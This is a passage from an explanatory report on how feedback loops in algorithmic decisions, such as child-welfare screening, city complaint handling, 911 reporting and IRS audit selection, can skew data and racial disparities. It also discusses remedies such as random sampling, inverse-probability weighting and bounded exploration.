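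As a control, the team looked at hospital visits for cancer, which neglect should not cause. Overall, they found no clear relationship between these visits and the risk scores. For non-Black children, however, high-risk calls were associated with 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit, slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injuries. The scores may therefore partly reflect which families use the hospital.

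### Screeners who disagree with the score

Under Version 1, the tool labelled the highest-scoring calls "mandatory" screen-ins, but staff investigated only 61 percent of them. The county explains that many involved older children with long histories in the system and new allegations that didn't sound like abuse or neglect to the screeners.

Screeners also seem to have noticed when the tool was wrong. During its first year, a technical fault caused it to show some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and her colleagues found that screeners' decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the scores displayed. The screeners must have been using other information, presumably the call and the family's records. According to the county's summary of later interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, screeners said they built a story of what had happened from the details of the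 allegation, and some felt pressure to follow the score.

They now follow the high scores more often. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared calls from before the tool with calls from October 2019 onwards, after the 2019 rebuild:

| Risk category | Share investigated before the tool | Share investigated with the tool | Number investigated before | Number investigated with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
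| Low-risk default | 31% | 19% | 1,215 | 339 |
| Low | 36% | 27% | 1,691 | 541 |
| Medium | 47% | 40% | 3,641 | 1,822 |
| High | 52% | 53% | 4,171 | 2,882 |
| High-risk default | 51% | 82% | 3,505 | 4,185 |

(The numbers count each child in a call separately, and the two periods differ in length.)

### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have produced on its own, and concluded that the workers' judgement reduced racial disparities.

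Two of the tool's developers and an economist responded to this in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024). They call the comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compare staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, and it roughly halved the gap among calls with similar scores and other characteristics. It also cut the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent.

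Both results can be true, since staff could improve on a tool that itself improves on unaided staff. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to a feedback loop than the developers acknowledge, because it suggests what would happen if screeners gradually stopped disagreeing with the score. Screeners have already become less likely to dismiss high-scoring calls.

The improvement also may not have lasted. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly estimates, the gap fell when the county introduced the tool and then "rebounded over time". Their data end before October 2019. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's later data, the county investigated 56.6 percent of calls about Black children and 43.2 percent of those about white children. The gap was 13.5 points, up from 6.7 before the tool.

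After adjustment for risk score, age and other factors, however, the gap fell from 5.0 to 3.4 points. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports this as eliminating 32 percent of the gap but doesn't mark the reduction as statistically significant.

The adjusted gap can shrink while the overall gap grows because Black children more often get high scores. Under Version 1, 47 percent of them scored 15 or more by the end of 2017, compared with 39 percent of white children. Even if staff treat Black and white children with the same score more alike, the overall gap can grow if they also investigate far more of the highest-scoring children. The pandemic and a 2019 rule about families with open cases may also have contributed.

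The main disagreement is over whether to adjust for the score. If the score measures danger equally well for both groups, the adjusted figure is fairer. If missing private records make some families look safer than they are, adjusting for the score hides some of the disparity. Scores are less closely linked to injuries for Black children, which is a reason to be cautious about the adjusted figure. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince acknowledge that nobody knows the true rate of maltreatment in either group, so a change in investigation rates could mean more fairness or less. Without those true rates, nobody can calculate the equity gap either.

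Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer errors for both races, but they define errors by whether the child is later removed from home. If the county dismisses a call and nobody calls again, the dismissal may count as correct even if the child comes to harm.

A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, avoids part of this problem. Grimon and Mills (2022) gave staff access to a similar score for randomly chosen calls and found fewer child hospital visits for injuries and smaller racial gaps. The trial is stronger evidence than any before-and-after comparison, although only 4 percent of the children in that county's system were Black.

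### What overrides leave for the next model

If staff always followed the low-risk default, the county would get no new outcomes for low-scoring calls. A later version of the model would have to estimate their risk from other calls or old data, and an error in the score could persist indefinitely. Overrides weaken this loop because they put some low-scoring families back into the training data.

In the lowest score category, investigated records fell from 1,215 before the tool to 339 with it, and those followed by a child's removal from home within 180 days fell from about 50 to 9. The lowest category's share of all investigated records dropped from 9 to 3 percent, while the highest category's rose from 25 to 42 percent. A model trained on the newer records would have much more data on high-scoring families than on low-scoring ones.

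The overrides are also far from a random sample. A supervisor who investigates a low-scoring call probably heard something worrying, so these families are likely to be at higher risk than the ones the county dismissed. Treating them as representative would repeat the error in the example with 200 calls and make low-scoring calls look too dangerous. Investigating a few low-scoring calls at random would fix this, but an unnecessary investigation is a lot to impose on a family.

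At the high-risk end of the scale, the data has become more complete because staff follow the tool more often. They now dismiss 18 percent of the highest-risk calls instead of 49 percent, so their unrecorded reasons for dismissing calls distort the outcome data less.

The county could recover some of those reasons. Since Version 2, supervisors have had to justify in writing any decision to dismiss a high-risk call. If analysts turned these notes into data, a later model could use some of what the screener knew. But as Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the rules, the documentation requirement applies only to the high-risk default, so the notes would add little information about low-scoring calls, where outcomes are scarcest.

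## Britain and Milwaukee: whether past treatment changes who reports

In the North and South example, residents report the same fraction of hazards in every round, whatever the city does. But people who complain and get no response may not complain again, and people who fear the police may stop calling them. The city's decisions in one round could then change which complaints it receives in the next, creating a feedback loop through residents' behavior.

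### Second reports on FixMyStreet

The charity mySociety launched the website FixMyStreet in 2007 so that people in the UK could report potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems. The site forwards each report to the local council. The council, the person who reported the problem or any other user can later mark it as fixed.

Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto (2017), in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, examined whether people report again after someone fixes their first problem. They had 399,364 reports from 154,957 users, most of whom had reported only once. (The text ends the data in February 2013, but a note to one table gives February 2014.)

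In the raw data, 24.1 percent of users whose first problem was marked as fixed sent a second report, compared with 13.6 percent of the rest. This comparison is misleading because users marked about 80 percent of the fixes themselves, and those who return to the site to do that are already unusually engaged. Sjoberg and colleagues therefore excluded everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. They counted a fix only if someone else marked it within 35 days, and a further report only if it came after that and within a year of the first.

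This left 78,626 users. After adjustment for the date, the council, the type of problem and whether the user had attached a photo, 18.2 percent of users whose problem was marked as fixed reported again, compared with 11.6 percent of those whose problem wasn't, a relative increase of 57 percent.

Sjoberg and colleagues say they can't estimate a causal effect. A careful person may write a clearer report, which gets a faster repair, and may also be more likely to report again regardless of the repair. The photo is only a rough measure of how careful the person is. The difference also probably looks too small, because some councils will have filled potholes that nobody marked as fixed.

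A bigger difficulty for a city trying to estimate reporting probabilities is that users can only report again if they come across another problem, and the data don't show how many potholes each user walked past without reporting. The data also don't include users' race or income, so they can't show whether disappointment reduces one group's reports more than another's.

### Sidewalk repairs in Buenos Aires

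An experiment in Buenos Aires avoids most of these problems. For *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) worked with the city government on 1,096 blocks, each with an unresolved complaint about a broken sidewalk. She randomly assigned 509 of the blocks to get repairs first, between September 2015 and January 2016.

In the month after repairs began, complaints about other problems rose by about 20 percent on those blocks and the adjoining ones. Because the blocks were assigned at random, the two sets should have had similar numbers of problems, so the increase is good evidence that people became more likely to report them.

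However, the extra complaints came from residents other than those who had complained about the sidewalks, and most of these residents had not complained since at least January 2013. The only complaints that the original complainants made more often were about faults with the repair itself. This makes it harder to read the FixMyStreet result as the effect of a repair on the person who asked for it.

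Trucco found that utility companies' work on the same kinds of sidewalk had no such effect, which suggests that the city's repairs did more than remind people of other problems. The increase was also smaller where the city had taken longer to respond to the original complaint. Residents seem to have learned that the city responds to complaints, although most of the effect came in the first month.

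Trucco also modelled how complaints and repairs could reinforce each other. Let σ be the share of residents who complain and π the chance that the government responds:

π = *G*((1 + σ)γ)

σ = *F*(π*M*)

*M* is the value of a repair to a resident, and γ is the political support that the government gains by responding or loses by failing to. *F* and *G* describe how the costs of complaining and of responding vary. If, at some equilibrium, a small rise in π would attract enough complaints to raise π by even more, the model has several equilibria, and two identical neighbourhoods can settle at different levels of complaints and service.

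Some evidence supports the return link, from complaints to repairs. Complaints about trees rose by 58 percent after the sidewalk repairs. Over the next six months the city did more tree work on the repaired blocks, but only where many tree complaints had already accumulated. Trucco calls this evidence suggestive and thinks a single repair is probably too small to move a block to a different equilibrium.

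### What residents notice

The difference between the British and Argentine results matters for the equity gap. Suppose the 36 percent difference on FixMyStreet is causal, so that people whose complaints the city ignores become 36 percent less likely to report their next hazard. Under the plain rule, where inspectors visit half of the complaints in each district, the probability of reporting would fall from 0.6 to about 0.49 in North and from 0.3 to about 0.25 in South, so North's would still be twice South's.

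They would fall to about 0.54 and 0.20 if the visit rates were 71 and 9 percent, as in the fourth round under the rule that multiplies complaints by confirmed hazards. Their ratio would then rise from 2 to 2.7.

But if people respond to the repairs they see around them, as in Buenos Aires, even the plain rule could widen the gap, because North gets twice as many visits as South.

In *Unequal Responsiveness in City Service Delivery*, Hamel and Holliday (2024) studied 42 million 311 calls in American cities and found that rich, white neighbourhoods get faster responses on average. They think this may be because poor and non-white neighbourhoods ask for services that take more time and resources. That would make deliberate bias less likely, but a resident who waits for months may be discouraged from reporting again whatever the reason for the delay.

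The discouragement may also spread from one agency to another. Cheng and Liu (2018), in *Service Cynicism*, found that the time New York takes to fix 311 problems such as potholes is related to residents' later willingness to file misdemeanour complaints with the police. Slow road repairs could therefore affect the data used to forecast crime.

The feedback loop can also broaden who reports. Using surveys of San Francisco residents from 2011, 2013 and 2015, *Citizen Representation in City Government-Driven Crowdsourcing* found no systematic socio-economic bias in who used 311, and some evidence that the city's responsiveness was drawing in a more diverse public. In the two field experiments in Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs's *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* (2021), however, timely responses sustained reporting only among early recruits and the people who had been reporting the longest.

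### 911 calls after a police beating

In October 2004, Milwaukee police officers, most of them off duty, severely beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. The public learned of it on February 6, 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* published the story.

In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) looked for a change in the number of 911 calls about crime. They counted weekly calls in 596 small neighbourhoods from March 2004 to December 2005 and fitted a trend to the weeks before the story. They extended that trend to estimate how many calls people would have made without the story, adjusting for the month, the neighbourhood and recorded crime.

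They estimated that the story reduced calls to the police by about 22,200 over the following year. Residents made about 110,000 calls in that time, so roughly one in six expected calls was never made. Neighbourhoods where at least two-thirds of residents were Black accounted for 56 percent of the drop. Calls about car accidents did not fall, which suggests that the cause wasn't a general problem with the 911 service.

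Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, showed that this result depended on one unusual week at the end of the data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same analysis found no statistically significant effect on crime calls overall or on calls about violence. The raw call numbers were also stable in the weeks around the story. Two other methods, which relied less on data from many weeks later, found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city as a whole.

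Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk replied in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020). They agreed that the unusual week needed scrutiny and removed it, but argued that stable calls were a warning sign. The story came out in February, when crime is low, and recorded crime then rose as the weather warmed, while calls stayed fairly flat from January to March. After adjusting for temperature, they again found a significant decline in calls.

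In the new estimates, however, calls returned to the expected level within a few months, compared with more than a year in the original study. This is a large difference for anyone worried about a lasting gap in the data, although Desmond and colleagues describe the results as highly consistent with their original findings. The estimate of 22,200 missing calls is no longer reliable because it came from the model that included the unusual week. A shorter decline remains plausible, but the evidence for it depends on how one adjusts for the season.

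The Milwaukee estimate also depends on the adjustment for recorded crime. Police learn of many crimes from callers, so if people stop calling, recorded crime falls too. Desmond and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to make their estimate too small.

### Counting gunshots as well as calls

A better measure of crime would not rely on anyone calling the police. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2023) used microphones that detect gunfire in 13 American cities, much as the Kansas City study used pavement scores, and divided the number of 911 calls by the number of gunshots detected. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, this ratio fell by about half and stayed low until the end of the year.

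Most of the fall in the ratio of 911 calls to gunshots came from the gunshots, which more than doubled, while calls dropped by nearly a quarter. Since most 911 calls have nothing to do with gunfire, doubling the gunshots would halve the ratio even if people were as willing to call as before. Calls specifically about gunfire are a fairer test of that willingness. They rose for about four weeks and then fell quickly, and their ratio to gunshots also ended nearly 50 percent lower.

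City Journal's *Did George Floyd Death Weaken Trust in Cops* argued that an earlier version of the study might have detected a decline in police activity rather than in public trust. The 2023 version excludes the calls that police were most likely to have initiated and finds a similar drop. It also reports that crime victims became more likely to give fear of police harassment as a reason for not reporting. These findings make a real loss of trust more likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

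Ang and colleagues found similar declines in mostly Black, mostly Hispanic and mostly white neighbourhoods. An equal decline everywhere may leave the equity gap unchanged. If reporting halved in both North and South, the city would receive 300 complaints from North and 150 from South. Its 450 inspections would just cover them all, and inspectors would still reach 30 percent of North's hazards and 15 percent of South's.

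### A model in which dissatisfied users leave

None of these field studies involved a retrained classifier. The evidence that losing participants can make a model worse for those who remain comes from theory and simulation. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines services such as speech recognition, where people who get poor results may stop using the product and so stop supplying data.

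In their model, the expected number of users from group *k* changes in each training round according to

λ<sub>*k*</sub><sup>(*t*+1)</sup> = λ<sub>*k*</sub><sup>(*t*)</sup> ν(*R*<sub>*k*</sub>) + *b*<sub>*k*</sub>

where λ<sub>*k*</sub><sup>(*t*)</sup> is the number in round *t*, *R*<sub>*k*</sub> is the group's average error and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> is the number of new users. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. The group's share of the training data is its λ divided by the total for all groups.

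Users leaving does not by itself cause a spiral. Suppose 100 new users from each group arrive every round, and the share who leave equals the error rate. A group with a constant error rate of 10 percent settles at 1,000 users, and one with a constant rate of 20 percent settles at 500.

The gap grows if a group's error rises as its share of the data shrinks. This can happen because developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, so a model that can't fit both groups well will tend to fit the larger one better. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that the average can even improve, because the group with the worst results counts for less of it. A city that tracked only overall accuracy could mistake the loss of a neighbourhood's complaints for an improvement in the model.

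### When equal participation is unstable

Suppose *k* groups start with equal numbers and equal errors. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this balance is unstable, meaning that a small disturbance will grow, if

ρ > *k*(1 − ν) / |ν′|

Here ρ measures how strongly a change in the mix of users affects the groups' errors. On the right, 1 − ν is the fraction of users who leave each round, and |ν′| is how sharply that fraction rises with the error. Equality is therefore fragile when the groups need different models and when users react strongly to errors.

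In their simplest example, the model must output a single number, while everyone in one group wants −1 and everyone in the other wants 1. The error is the squared distance from what a person wants, and the fraction who stay is e<sup>−*R*</sup>. With equal groups, the model outputs 0, and everyone has an error of 1. Then ρ is 4 and the right-hand side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the balance is unstable. If the groups start with 1,010 and 990 users, the difference of 20 grows to about 22 in the next round, and eventually the model outputs exactly the number one group wants.

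A small change in the assumptions reverses this. If people also differed within each group, enough to raise the error at the balanced point from 1 to 1.2, the right-hand side would be about 4.6, and a difference of 20 would shrink to about 18. More people would leave each round, but equal numbers of newcomers would replace them, which would narrow the difference between the groups.

The model also has no limit on the number of users, so a perfectly satisfied group grows forever as new members arrive and nobody leaves. A city district has a limited number of residents and hazards, so its complaints should not completely crowd out those from other districts.

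### Tests with simulated users

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier for two groups that each began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round. At first, the classifier was about equally accurate for both groups. Random differences then gave one group slightly more influence, and in most runs, accuracy for the other group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. A city that retrains its model once a year would take 300 years to complete that many rounds, although the speed of the decline depends on the simulation's settings.

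They also tested an autocomplete system with people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They trained versions of it on sets of tweets that were 10 to 90 percent African-American English. Each participant used one version to retype ten tweets in either African-American or Standard American English, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. There were 50 participants for each combination of system and dialect, or 1,000 in total.

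Hashimoto and colleagues used these answers to simulate how many users each group would have over time. The experiment gives some support for a link between a model's training data and people's satisfaction. But nobody actually left the service, and the researchers assigned participants to a dialect regardless of how they spoke.

### Minimising the worst-case loss

The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the average loss (the penalty for errors) in the training data, the model minimises the highest average loss it could have if the mix of cases were somewhat different. In practice, the training procedure looks for settings θ that minimise

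E[max(0, ℓ(θ; *Z*) − η)²]

where ℓ is the loss on case *Z* and η is a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three cases have losses of 0.8, 1.5 and 2. They contribute 0, 0.25 and 1, so the procedure ignores the first and concentrates on the last.

This can be done without knowing which group each person belongs to, but it requires a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. That limit determines how different a mix of groups the model must prepare for. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's share will stay above the limit if the worst-case loss is low enough and other conditions hold, but they say this is hard to verify in practice.

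In the simulation with two groups, the remedy kept accuracy at about 80 percent for the group that had previously fared worse. In the autocomplete test, it raised minority users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and raised the share of them who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. Users of Standard American English became slightly less satisfied.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or criminal justice, because the cases with the highest losses may not come from the groups that have suffered discrimination. Some may be data errors or deliberate attempts to mislead the model.

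Hashimoto and colleagues did not fit their model to complaints. A speech recogniser's mistakes directly annoy its users, but a tenant sees only whether an inspector comes, not whether the classifier was wrong. The tenant may be happy with a visit that the city counts as a false alarm. To apply the model, a city would need to know how visits, delays and refusals affect each group's reporting, which the FixMyStreet data can't show.

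The remedy also can't give extra weight to complaints that the city never inspected or that tenants were too discouraged to make, because it needs a recorded outcome to calculate a loss.

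## United States tax audits: what randomly chosen inspections reveal

Cities rarely learn what inspectors would have found in the places they skipped. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can estimate what it would have found among the taxpayers it didn't audit, because it audits some taxpayers at random each year.

These random audits form the National Research Program, which covers about 15,000 tax returns a year. The IRS sorts returns into groups by income and the tax credits claimed, then picks some at random from each group. An examiner checks the chosen returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. It put the gap at $441 billion in 2019.

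In all other audits, called operational audits, the IRS picks returns where it expects to find a problem. These accounted for about 98 percent of audited returns for 2014. Most take place by letter and cover only a few items.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, explain that the agency trains one of its risk models, the Discriminant Function System, on random audits rather than operational ones. A mistake in this year's targeting therefore can't distort next year's model the way misdirected patrols can when their records are used for the next crime forecast.

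Even the random sample covers only people who filed a tax return, so it misses those who should have filed and didn't, much as complaint records miss hazards that nobody reports.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Random audits can also show whether targeted audits are fair. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used about 72,000 random audits, along with 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 operational audits.

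The IRS doesn't record race, so researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, last name and census block group (an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people). The calculation starts from the Black share of the population, about 12 percent, or odds of about 0.14 to 1. If a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the last name three times as common, and living in that block group four times as common, the odds become 0.14 × 2 × 3 × 4, or about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77 percent. This method assumes that the three pieces of information are independent within each race, which they probably aren't.

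Elzayn and colleagues used these probabilities to estimate audit rates for Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways. The first method counts a taxpayer with a 77 percent probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This mixes the two groups, so it tends to understate the difference between them. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and uses its values at 0 and 100 percent as the rates for non-Black and Black taxpayers. It overstates the difference if people with typically Black names or addresses are audited more often regardless of their own race.

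To check the direction of these errors, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which people state their race. The first method's estimate was indeed too low and the second's too high, so the true figure should lie between them. The two estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The lower figure comes from audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for everyone else.

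### Which errors the IRS looks for

Most of the racial disparity in audit rates arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that the IRS pays even to those who owe no tax. The IRS audits these claimants more often than it audits most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. Among claimants alone, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. Selection was largely automatic and didn't use race.

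Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to test whether Black claimants were audited more often because they underpaid more. Operational audits alone could not answer this, because they reveal underpayment only among people the IRS already suspected. When the researchers grouped claimants by how much they had underpaid, the estimated audit rate was higher for Black claimants at every level.

They then treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population and simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. Each simulation selected about 1.45 percent of claimants, the same share the IRS selected. The rates below use the first, more cautious method of estimating race.

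| Basis for choosing audits | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the disparity depends on what the model predicts. A search for overclaimed credits mostly finds people who wrongly claimed a child. The rules for claiming children are complicated, especially for unmarried couples and extended families, and these errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns. A search for total underpayment mostly finds people who hid business income, some of whom hid so much that they appeared poor enough for the credit. The largest of these cases disproportionately involve taxpayers who aren't Black.

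The IRS keeps its exact selection method secret, but government documents describe its main programme for these claimants as a search for ineligible credit claims. The simulated model with that aim also produced audit rates close to the real ones. Elzayn and colleagues therefore have good grounds for treating the choice of target as a major cause.

Selecting returns by the model's predictions of overclaiming produced a wider racial gap (1.75 percentage points) than selecting them by true overclaiming would (1.08). Missing records are one possible reason. The IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and certificates for children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack information about the father.

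Random inspections cannot correct for a badly chosen prediction target. The simulated models learned only from random audits, so no feedback loop had distorted their data, yet one of them still selected Black claimants at 2.6 times the rate of others. A city could also collect perfectly representative inspection results and still train its classifier to predict the wrong outcome.

Changing the target would also raise the IRS's costs. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the IRS kept the number of audits the same but targeted total underpayment, the share involving substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but the agency might have to audit fewer claimants until it had enough trained staff.

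In 2023, the IRS announced plans to study whether it could audit more business deductions by mail, which would be cheaper. Elzayn and colleagues found similar disparities in several tax years from 2010 to 2018, but their data can't show whether the gap has narrowed since then.

### Counting an audit by its chance of selection

Random audits are expensive and are often of honest taxpayers, which creates pressure to do fewer of them. Henderson and colleagues looked for a way to use the same audits both to raise money and to measure the tax gap. This requires inverse-probability weighting, because audits chosen to raise money are not representative.

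Suppose an agency has 10,000 returns and considers 1,000 of them risky. It audits half of the risky returns and finds an average of $2,000 in unpaid tax. It audits 1 percent of the other 9,000 and finds an average of $100. The plain average over its 590 audits is about $1,710, because 500 of them come from the risky group.

To correct this, the agency divides each result by the return's chance of selection:

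estimated average = (1 / *N*) × Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub> / *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *N* is the number of returns, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the unpaid tax found on audited return *i*, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is its chance of selection. Each risky return now counts as 2 and each of the others as 100. The total is $2 million from the risky group plus $900,000 from the rest, or $290 per return. The method is right on average because a return with a 1 percent chance of selection appears in one sample out of a hundred and then counts a hundred times.

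If the agency had audited none of the 9,000, the estimate would have left out their $900,000, because there would have been no records to weight. No one could have told from the 500 remaining audits that almost a third of the unpaid tax was missing.

Very small chances of selection cause a different problem. If auditors found $20,000 hidden in a single return from the larger group, it would add $2 million to the estimated total, because each return in that group is counted 100 times. An estimate that is correct on average over many samples can therefore be badly wrong in the one sample an agency has.

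### Raising revenue while measuring the tax gap

Henderson and colleagues' method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. It groups returns with similar predictions, gives groups with higher predictions a higher chance of selection, and draws returns at random within the chosen group. Every return has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the audited returns can be weighted to estimate results for all returns.

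They tested it on random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating these as the whole population and allowing each method 600 audits a year. They also delayed each year's results, since real audits take time to finish. The table compares one version of their method with three alternatives:

| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the population estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that found under $200 |
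|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first three methods raised similar amounts, and these figures are uncertain enough that their order could be due to chance. A 10 percent random share therefore cost little revenue, and it removed more than half of the average error.

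The new method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, had an average error close to zero, but its estimates varied widely from run to run. Taking both bias and variation into account, its estimates would typically be off by about 25 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the second method, which uses a model to estimate the average. Henderson and colleagues reject that model because it has no guarantee against bias, which matters to an agency legally required to produce statistically valid estimates. Bias is also a concern for a city that retrains every year, because random errors tend to cancel out over the years, whereas a consistent error in one direction can build on itself.

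The method that always chose the highest predictions did surprisingly well at finding unpaid tax. It kept auditing a varied mix of returns, probably because returns changed from year to year and some of its predictions were wrong. Henderson and colleagues warn that such accidental variety may not be enough in a larger population. It would also be little help to a city whose neighbourhoods change slowly. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the IRS was incorporating the results of this and related research into its audit selection.

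### Ten percent at random in North and South

The same ideas apply to the two districts whose gap grows when a city multiplies complaints by the previous round's confirmed hazards. Suppose that, from round 2, the city sets aside 45 of its 450 inspections (10 percent), splits them equally between North and South, and chooses complaints at random within each district. It still allocates the other 405 inspections using the unweighted total of all confirmed hazards.

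If *x* is North's share of the last round's confirmed hazards, the growing rule gives North 2*x* / (1 + *x*) of the 405, because North also has twice as many complaints. North's next share is therefore

0.9 × 2*x* / (1 + *x*) + 0.05

This stops changing when *x* is about 0.905. North then gets roughly 407 inspections and South 43, so inspectors reach 41 percent of North's hazards and 4 percent of South's. That is better than South's share shrinking towards zero, but it is still a poor result. The random visits guarantee South a minimum number of records, but under the rule, hundreds of records from North still outnumber them.

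Weighting makes much better use of the same visits. At that point, a complaint has a 68 percent chance of a visit in North and a 14 percent chance in South. Dividing each district's confirmed hazards by these chances gives 600 in North and 300 in South. If the city allocates the 405 inspections in proportion to these weighted counts, North gets 270 and South gets 135, which returns the ratio to 2 to 1. The random visits bring the totals to about 292 and 158. The city must also stop multiplying by complaints, which the weighted counts already reflect, or the ratio for the 405 inspections would be 4 to 1.

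Without the random visits, the weights would soon become useless. By round 9, South would average less than one inspection per round. By round 12, it would average one inspection about every nine rounds, and that single record would have to count as roughly 2,700 hazards.

The remaining 2-to-1 ratio is the reporting gap. Every inspection so far has started from a complaint, so an unreported hazard has no chance of being inspected, and reweighting the city's records cannot change that. The city has to inspect some homes where nobody has complained, unless it already knows the two reporting probabilities and can correct for them.

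That takes many visits. Suppose each district has 20,000 homes, so its 1,000 hazards affect 5 percent of them. If inspectors visited 400 random homes in each district, they would find about 20 hazards per district, which scales up to 1,000. If South had only 500 hazards, they would find about 10 there, so this sample would usually tell the two cases apart. But at 45 visits per round, the 800 visits would take 18 rounds, and residents' willingness to report might change in the meantime.

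### Looking beyond the model's first choices

The IRS already had a random sample, but many decision-makers have only the results of past choices. Lenders, the usual example, can observe repayment only on loans they grant. Researchers use the term "exploration" for deliberately departing from the model's preferred choices, and they disagree about how far it should go.

Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh prove in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* that a lender in their model will keep overestimating its applicants' scores if it never explores by lending to people below its cut-off, because it sees only those above the cut-off. Exploring at every score corrects the error but means lending to people who are very unlikely to repay, so the paper proposes exploring only a limited distance below the cut-off.

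For example, a lender might accept everyone with a score above 700 and a random few between 600 and 700. Suppose it estimates that bad borrowers in that range have a median score of 660. If the bad borrowers it observes there have a median of 640, it lowers its estimate and calculates new limits for the next round. To keep the sample balanced, it also leaves out some records from above the cut-off, much as the filter for Oakland's patrol data discards some discovered crimes.

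The lender in this example still knows nothing about applicants below 600, because it never accepts them. Yang and colleagues get around this by assuming the lender knows the general shape of the distribution and has only one number to learn, such as its average. A city would find that assumption hard to justify for hazards that nobody has reported. Even with it, the method didn't fully correct the estimate for high-income non-white people in a test on census data, because the data contained only 1,080 of them.

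In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024) instead require that every kind of applicant have some chance of selection, but limit the share of accepted applicants who turn out to be bad choices. Their program uses its classifier for familiar kinds of applicants and chooses randomly among the rest.

With a limit of 15 percent, suppose the program accepts 850 familiar applicants, of whom at most 7.5 percent should be bad choices. It can then accept

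850 × (0.15 − 0.075) / (1 − 0.15) = 75

unfamiliar ones. Even if all 75 are bad choices, the total is about 139 out of 925, or 15 percent.

In their simulated lending test on census data, a good choice earned 200 and a bad one lost 500. Their program, with fairness measures in both parts, earned an average of 74,100 per round, close to the 75,700 that a classifier with complete data would earn. Bounded exploration lost 14,700, and its racial gap in true-positive rates was 12 percentage points, compared with 6 for their program.

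These payoffs largely explain the loss. A lender with them loses money once more than 29 percent of its choices are bad, and 35 percent of bounded exploration's choices were bad. For inspections, a missed hazard is often worse than a wasted visit, so the ranking might change. A 15 percent limit would also be unrealistic for most inspectors. In Henderson and colleagues' test, even the method that found the most unpaid tax found less than $200 in 36.5 percent of its audits.

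The benefit of exploring was also small in this test. A fairness-constrained classifier with no deliberate exploration earned 71,100, which is 3,000 less than the one that explored and well within the margin of error. The theoretical guarantees hold only if each round has at least as many applicants as there are possible combinations of characteristics, which could be enormous.

### Fairness when decisions change people

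These methods mostly treat applicants as a fixed population. But a loan can improve or damage someone's credit score, which affects the next lending decision. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study lenders whose decisions change their future applicant population.

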